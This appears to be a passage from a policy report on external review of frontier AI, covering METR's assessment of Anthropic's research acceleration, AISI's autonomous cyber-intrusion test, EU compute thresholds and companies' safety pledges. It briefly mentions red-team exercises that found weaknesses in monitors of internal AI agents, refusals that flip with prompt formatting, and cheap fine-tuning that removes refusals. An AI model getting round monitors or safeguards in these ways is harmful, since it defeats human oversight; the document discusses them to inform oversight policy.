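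METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it could see, which included training compute, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

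METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a ratio near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

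Anthropic covered the same subject in its August risk report, and METR was able to read the private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

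In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The gap between 1.97 and "not yet 2" is tiny, and the dispute was more about emphasis than numbers. The emphasis mattered because doubled progress was part of Anthropic's own definition of dramatic acceleration, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Readers of the public report could not tell what it left out. In the week METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had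 probably already met it.

The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR disclosed in the opening note of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR had kept the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and saw only the public version, points out that the redacted material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement, but a smaller one than seeing the evidence would be.

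METR has often had less access than this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relying on the internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing.

Even so, METR has found problems more than once. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR's *Updates* page also lists two three-week exercises in which outsiders attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities, which suggests that the companies' own staff had missed them.

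### The UK institute's cyber test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. On 1 December 2026, it reported in the blog post *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help. The network had strong security controls, and AISI had not planted a weakness for the models to find. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

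The results show how much now depends on the models' cyber safeguards. AISI tested the models with those safeguards off, and a configuration mistake gave them some extra access at the start, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably judge that openly released models added little to what attackers already had. It would be hard to say that about a model like these if anyone could download it.

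AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, but the decision to release it remained OpenAI's. AISI published its results about two weeks after the launch. By then OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, and Constantin reports that AISI's results supported this rating. The outside test was still useful because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could cite a test that OpenAI had not run when it told organisations to reassess their defences.

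### Tests that wear out

AISI took five months to build that network, its hardest test, and expected it to stay difficult for much longer, but it stopped being hard the first time it was used. METR has a similar problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities they measure are getting harder to measure.

Tests of safeguards are unreliable in a different way. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the format of a prompt switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. It also takes many trials to show that a failure is rare. If a tester sees no failures in n independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. So 3,000 clean trials show only that the rate is probably below one in a thousand, and showing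 that it is below one in a billion would take about three billion trials. This calculation works only if the trials resemble the requests that attackers will make.

Levy and Perl suggest that an authority should set an acceptable failure rate and the conditions it applies to. Testers would then use samples to estimate an upper limit on the real rate. Their statistical method doesn't need access to a model's internals. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, it came within 1% of the exact answer. But it covers accidental errors and deliberately leaves out malicious attacks, so it suits the automatic braking system in their case study much better than it suits a model that hackers might misuse.

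Immature tests are a bigger problem for licensing than for other kinds of review. A licensing authority needs results solid enough to justify keeping a product off the market, whereas a reviewer who only publishes findings can report that the tests were inconclusive. Weak tests are also not a reason to leave the decision to the developer, which has to rely on much the same tests.

### Who pays, and who can end the visit

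In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and compared this to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work inside the bank. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the evaluator METR is not comparable to a bank supervisor, because supervisors have government authority and Anthropic can dismiss METR at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges thought was worth millions of dollars.

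Some of this criticism now looks overstated. Two months later METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on a question that mattered a great deal to the company, and it had already criticised the February report. Neither review seems to have been written to please Anthropic. METR also relies on donations and has a policy of disclosing conflicts of interest it can't remove.

Gyges is right about authority, though, because Anthropic decided how much METR could see. It has since brought six METR employees into its offices but can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A law could fix much of this without creating a licensing system. For example, it could give approved reviewers a right to see company records and require developers to pay into a fund that the regulator uses to hire the reviewers.

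Insurers might also pay for audits, since they lose money if a client's safety claims are false. The Decoder reports that the AI Underwriting Company helps fund AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage founded. Employees of leading AI companies also fund it, so AVERI has its own potential conflicts of interest to manage.

### Secrets and false confidence

Attackers could steal a developer's secrets through any reviewer with deep access. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR access key for public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but described both incidents as near-misses. To limit leaks, METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, and its staff use codenames for the most sensitive projects. Reviewers can also work on the developer's premises and equipment, as the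 six METR employees at Anthropic do.

Better access makes the secrecy problem worse for the public, because a reviewer who sees more secrets may be able to publish only a smaller share of the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents evaluators as a way round this, because they see what the company can't publish and then share their conclusions. A public authority could read the evidence itself. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to demand METR's full report, and in the EU the AI Office can already request information from developers.

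A favourable review can also do harm if it makes customers and regulators less careful. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, says that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but not replace them. Its members have an interest in keeping control of those processes, but they are right. A reviewer who visits for three weeks can find a flaw in a monitoring system, but the company has to keep the system working after the reviewer leaves.

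Outside reviews just before launch, like other checks at the point of sale, also come too late to address some risks. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release, for instance when a company's own staff use them. Reviewers can at least state clearly what they did not examine. Jurkovic and colleagues put the limits of their evidence at the top of their review, which makes it hard to mistake for a full audit.

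### Too few reviewers

Gyges put METR's staff at about 35 people, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. AVERI hoped to raise $13 million to pay for 14 staff. Money may be easier to find than qualified staff, since METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Few people can assess the most advanced models, and the developers can offer them very high salaries.

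There are too few reviewers to examine every general-purpose model in depth, but probably enough for the few most advanced ones. METR's assessment of Anthropic took two and a half full-time staff less than three months, and only a handful of companies build models at that level. Requiring reviews by law would also give more people a reason to learn the work. Until they do, regulators have to assign the available reviewers to the models most likely to be dangerous, and choose those models before anyone has tested them.

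## Whether training compute can tell which models are dangerous

A law that burdens only a few models needs a way to identify them, preferably without months of testing first. The EU relies mainly on training compute, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Legislators use compute as a rough guide to what a model can do, and its capabilities as a rough guide to the harm it could cause.

### Why legislators picked compute

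Heim and Koessler defend the measure in detail in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can easily calculate its training compute, and can estimate it before training starts because it has to plan how many chips it needs, whereas test results and user numbers are only available later. A company that rents out the chips could check the figure without learning how the model works. Compute is also expensive, so a threshold mostly spares small firms.

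Compute has also tracked capability fairly well. Researchers have found scaling laws, regular patterns in which a model's prediction errors fall as its training compute rises. Models that predict better also tend to do better on useful tasks, though the laws don't show which abilities a model will gain.

Heim and Koessler add that the threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute to stay below it will usually get a worse model. That is true if the developer trains the smaller model the same way as the larger one.

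### Two models on either side of the line

For a standard language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is a rule of thumb, based on about two operations per parameter for each token to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula needs adapting for models that use only some of their parameters on each token.

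Two of Meta's Llama models fall on either side of the line:

- 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the line.
- 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the line.

A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method, as long as the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25 and unknowingly exceeded the threshold of 10^25. This margin hardly matters for the largest models, which exceed the threshold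 many times over.

### What the Commission counts

The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They include a second, lower compute threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. Under this indicative test, a model qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, gives the draft threshold as 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its small example models came from academic and non-profit researchers and were not typical of models the Act should cover.

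The 10^23 threshold is roughly the amount of compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Compute matches parameter count only loosely. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters is above the threshold and one with 3.8 billion is below it, because the smaller model was trained on about eleven times as much text.

The test also has exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train and produces text, while a model below the compute threshold is general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

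For the 10^25 threshold, developers should count nearly all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it should count the computation for all 100. It doesn't have to count safety tests, which is sensible because a developer near the threshold would otherwise have a reason to test less.

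Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the main training run. They noted that later training usually took about 1% as much computation, although later improvements could raise a model's performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. Developers have since put far more computation into later training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The Commission's broader count therefore fits current training methods better than a count of the main run alone.

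### When someone else changes the model

Under the European Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company could therefore use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the 405-billion-parameter Llama model without becoming its provider, which is more than the top-tier threshold of 10^25. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a top-tier model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

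The rule is a poor guide to how much a modification changes the risk, because someone with a downloaded model can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission describes the one-third figure as only indicative, and its underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore pursue a company that removed a model's safeguards, but most companies will presumably check only the number.

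### More ability from less computation

Better training methods produce the same abilities with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026, well below the threshold. Heim and Koessler expected such progress to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, but even gradual changes would add up because the law is supposed to last for decades.

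Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has some evidence that the link between compute and capability is already loose. When developers don't disclose enough to calculate compute, the group estimates it from test scores, and it checked this method on models whose compute it knew. The method gave an estimate of about 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, three times the true figure. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24, it gave 1.5 × 10^25. Both models were below the threshold but performed like models above it. These two cases suggest that a model somewhat below the threshold can be as capable as one somewhat above it, but they don't show that the threshold is useless, because the method is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

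### Time to think

A model also uses computation when it answers, about two operations per parameter for each token. A 1,000-token answer from a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 1.4 × 10^14 operations. If the model first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as many. Models that have learned to reason at length can solve much harder problems this way, but none of this extra computation counts towards the threshold. Epoch AI thinks three of OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

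Changing the formula to fix this would be hard, because users decide after a model's release how long it works on a problem. Evaluators can deal with this by giving the model plenty of time during tests. But the threshold helps determine which models get tested, so a small model that becomes dangerous only after hours of reasoning could be missed.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student can acquire much of the teacher's skill for far less than it cost to train the teacher. The Commission doesn't count the teacher's training compute towards the student's total.

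Suppose a teacher model with a trillion parameters took 10^26 FLOP to train. It generates a trillion tokens of private training data, which uses about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A student model with 30 billion parameters then trains on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's trillion, which uses another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's official total is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. If the teacher's data were already public, the total would be 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

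There are good reasons not to count the teacher model's training compute toward the student's total. If it counted, a tiny model for a phone could be placed in the top tier because it learned from a very large one, and the student's developer may not know how much compute another company used to train the teacher. But distillation weakens the argument that staying below the threshold means accepting a worse model.

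The gap may be smaller when a company distils its own models. The Commission treats a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation as one reason it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins. A small model that a company distils from its flagship might therefore share the flagship's classification. That reasoning doesn't extend to a model that another company distils from the flagship for itself.

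### ESM3: a protein model outside the rules

Specialised models may be dangerous in one field without being general-purpose. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, for example, works with proteins instead of words. A user supplies part of a protein's chain of amino acids, part of its three-dimensional shape or some keywords about its function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to compare thousands of designs before making any in a laboratory. This could help people develop vaccines, but might also help someone design a pathogen.

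In May 2026, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues argued in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Commission should put ESM3 in the top tier. They divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and thought ESM3 might make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They judged this from the model's documentation rather than from experiments, and acknowledged that other researchers doubt whether current biological tools add much real-world risk. Their argument justifies asking EvolutionaryScale to assess the danger, but it doesn't establish that ESM3 is dangerous.

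ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the top-tier threshold. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, so this alone wouldn't rule ESM3 out of the top tier. The main obstacle is that only general-purpose models can be in that tier, and the Commission's test for one is whether it can "generate language", while ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also give models of "physical systems" as an example of what is normally out of scope.

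The Act itself is less clear, because it doesn't specify whether versatility within biology is enough to make a model general-purpose. Even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters, above the recitals' guide figure of a billion. Legislators evidently thought about biological models, since Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, had already counted a biology model with broad uses as general-purpose. Three of them also worked on the ESM3 paper, so this isn't independent support.

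Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine:

- The Commission could read "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3 under the existing law.
- It could revise its guidelines, either by dropping the language test or by accepting models that do many different tasks within one field.
- Legislators could amend the Act so that a model can be in the top tier without being general-purpose.
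- The EU could use other laws, such as export controls or its proposed Biotech Act.

They prefer combining the first two, because the Commission could act on both by itself. But the first is legally awkward. To designate ESM3, the Commission would have to find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a protein designer is hard to compare with a chatbot. An amendment would be slower, but it would let the Commission assess directly whether a specialised model is dangerous.

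The paper's figures also contain a mistake that affects the remedies. ESM3 comes in three sizes, and Qureshi and colleagues focus on the smallest because anyone can download it. They say training it took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP on 771 billion tokens. But the formula gives 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9), or about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of that figure. The higher number almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and would use that much compute if it went through the data between two and three times.

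If so, the downloadable version is also below the 10^23 line for general-purpose models. Dropping the language test would bring in the largest ESM3, which people can use only through the company's servers and safety filters, but not the downloadable version, which worries Qureshi and colleagues most. To cover that version, the Commission would have to treat it as an exception because of its versatility. Even then, it could not recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

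### Whether high capability is enough

The threshold may also catch models that pose little systemic risk. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (September 2025) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that high capability is necessary but not sufficient for a model to fall in the Act's top tier. Article 51, read alone, seems to put every model with high-impact capabilities there. They read it together with the Act's definition of systemic risk, which a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards might not meet.

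The Commission accepts part of this, but it won't accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the top tier. That makes it hard to think of an argument that would keep a powerful language model out. The Commission's position still seems better, because safeguards can fail and the top-tier duties require developers to check whether they work.

The definition also requires a risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues conclude that, under the current law, a risk counts only if the most advanced models make it considerably worse than less advanced models do. Help with biological weapons could qualify, but large-scale discrimination probably wouldn't, because older models discriminate too. They think this limit is a mistake, and point out that people have used fairly ordinary image models to make fake nude pictures of others.

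The bar for the top tier also moves as the technology improves, because the European Commission doesn't regard "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 could leave the top tier once better ones come out, even though it can still do everything it could before. That makes sense if the tier exists to watch for new dangers, but not if it is meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger.

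Hacker and colleagues would have the law define systemic risk by the harm, and make the choice of which models to regulate a separate, explicit decision. That decision could take other aims into account, such as sparing small companies or making the rules easy to apply. Compute could still be part of it, but the law would no longer imply that models below the threshold can't cause systemic harm.

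### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and argue that it should serve only as a first filter. A model that exceeds the compute threshold should be subject to notification, tests and a risk assessment, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs. They thought the EU's rules mostly worked this way.

This is a convincing answer to the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models. The developer of a harmless model has to do some extra work, but it can contest the classification, and a good risk assessment should show that the model needs few safeguards.

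The argument for using compute as a first filter is much less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold. A first filter is useful only if later checks can correct its mistakes, and a model that the filter misses may never reach those checks. The Commission can still designate such a model, but somebody has to notice the danger first. Heim and Koessler acknowledged the problem and said that other rules would cover some of these models, but it isn't clear which rules would cover ESM3.

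### What could replace or supplement it

The main alternatives have different weaknesses:

| Trigger | When a regulator can use it | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient, distilled and specialised models |
| Capability tests | Once there is a model to test | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| Number of users | After release | Dangerous models with few users |
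| Size of the company | At any time | Capable models from small developers |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about. But good tests are expensive, and a developer that wants to stay out of the top tier has no reason to get its model to perform its best on them. A short set of standard tests for every large model would be a reasonable compromise, and the Commission has said it may use benchmarks in future.

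The number of users is a useful measure for harms that grow with a model's reach, such as unfair hiring decisions. The EU's law on online platforms already reserves its strictest duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. User numbers are a poor guide to the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons, because a single user may be enough to cause the harm.

Hacker and colleagues mention provider size as another possible criterion. A rule based on company size could cover everything a large developer builds, including models it uses only internally, and would avoid arguments about whether two versions count as one model. But it would not cover a small company that distils a powerful model, and it would probably miss most specialised biology firms.

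Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to identify the most capable models, and with user numbers to identify the most popular. That seems better than replacing compute, because none of the other measures of risk is available before training. Neither combination would help much with a specialised model like ESM3 unless it included tests for the model's field.

### How many models are over the line

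When negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, perhaps three or four models exceeded it. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33, not counting separate versions of the same base model, and could not rule out another 22. It had enough information to call only nine of the 33 estimates "high-precision". Outsiders therefore often have to guess a model's training compute, although its developer can measure it easily.

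No equally thorough public count exists for December 2026, but the number is almost certainly much higher. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the following months. GovAI, an Oxford research centre, forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the total would be between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

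The threshold is also now far below the training compute of the largest models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, 46 times the threshold. Heim and Koessler found that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the threshold would have to rise 64-fold in three years, from 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, to keep pace with the largest models.

The EU should raise the compute threshold if the top tier is meant to contain only the few most advanced models, as the Act's definition suggests. It should lower the threshold if the tier is meant to contain every model above a fixed level of danger, because better methods let developers reach that level with less compute. Heim and Koessler describe reasons for both changes, including the growing burden on smaller developers if the threshold stays where it is.

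*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. The change could matter a great deal to Mistral. Epoch AI estimates that two of its models took 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so even a threefold increase would have put both below the threshold. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who is much more worried about catastrophe than about compliance costs, also supported revising the threshold.

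In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief governments that September on an update to the threshold. In February 2026 it had made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year and put aside work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That order is unfortunate, because better criteria might address distilled or specialised models and a new threshold would not. By April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, and it doesn't appear to have changed the figure since.

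## Whether companies keep their voluntary safety commitments

A developer knows far more about its own model than a regulator can learn from the amount of compute used to train it, which would be a good argument for self-regulation if companies reliably kept their promises. When France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in November 2023, there was almost no record of whether AI companies did. Companies have since made public promises to several governments, and researchers have checked whether many of those promises were kept.

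### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. According to the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), they would:

- have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses;
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
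- protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images;
- report publicly on the abilities and limits of significant new models;
- do research on risks to society;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody was responsible for checking that companies kept them. Those about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company whose models trailed GPT-4 had promised very little about them. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, under a somewhat wider scope, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

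At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in France the following February. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy database AGORA, required each company to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They could change their approach later, as long as they told the public why.

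At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### Half marks for the White House promises

The most careful check of the 2023 promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and answers each one for all 16 signatories using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 363 of the 480. The team settled the rest by discussion.

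The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, then Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did well on promises that were easy to keep. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. They averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that generate audio or images and got most of the points automatically.

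The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because the other five companies scored at most two-thirds, which keeps the average below 21%.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a promise, and a company may have good reasons not to publish details of its security. Some signatories barely develop models, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applied to them. Other marks were generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% is best read as the share of promises for which an outsider could find some evidence.

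The study also can't show what the promises achieved, because several of these companies were already testing their models with outside experts before July 2023. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to clarify what they would have done anyway.

### What arrived after Seoul

The Seoul promise was easier to check because it required companies to publish a framework by February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the 16 companies had not fully kept the promise by the deadline. This was a demanding test, since a company could publish a framework on time and still fail.

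Companies published more frameworks later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts 12, including two from companies that signed after the summit. Six signatories had published no framework, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai). Neither had published one by June 2026, more than a year after the deadline. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires a framework but seldom requires the company to publish it, so Mistral may have one that only the AI Office can see.

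Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is high, since nuclear operators have had decades to work out their procedures and AI developers have had a few years. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better without inventing new practices.

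Under the Seoul promise, it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds. But all 12 companies scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without defining them. Most signatories published a framework, but an outsider would often struggle to establish that a company had broken it.

The study covers only what the frameworks commit a company to do, so a company could score better or worse than its conduct deserves, depending on how its framework is written. SaferAI had also helped write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42.

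### Less disclosure than before

The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 indicators to score how much companies reveal about their models, from the training data to the effects on society. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

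Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers revised the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which lowered the average. They also had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, whereas in 2024 every company had prepared its own report.

Still, several companies scored much lower on the index in 2025 than in 2024. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between two and six. Mistral's fall is probably explained in part by its being one of the six companies without a report of its own, but Meta did prepare one. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, scored 66, up from 25 in 2023, but it no longer disclosed the training compute and energy use it had reported in 2024.

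The index doesn't measure compliance with any particular promise, though the White House commitment on public reporting covers some of the same topics. Signatories of the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than other companies. The code was only five months old when the results came out, and more open companies may have been more willing to sign it.

### Grades from a campaigning organisation

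The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives companies letter grades. For the July edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, and five of the companies answered its survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

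The institute campaigns for strict AI regulation, and its views affect what it measures. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. The effect is probably small, because these are only two of 37 indicators and both fall in the same area. But outsiders can't check its size, because the experts chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

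The index's specific findings are more useful than its grades. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model becomes too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. The wording of the companies' documents largely supports this.

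### Promises that companies rewrote

xAI has the worst record of the large American developers. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework committed it to share evaluation results. The draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. In August xAI published the final version, which no longer had those thresholds. The final version also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test the company's safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" throughout. The thresholds were only a draft, but it is hard to trust a limit that disappears a month after a model passes it.

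Google's lapses were milder. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish a model card until April. Google DeepMind later revised its framework and made several commitments vaguer. The old version set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, but the new one refers only to "historical rates". Such details matter because METR's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was largely about whether progress had doubled. The new version also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes, though they note that a company can simplify its public text without relaxing its internal practices.

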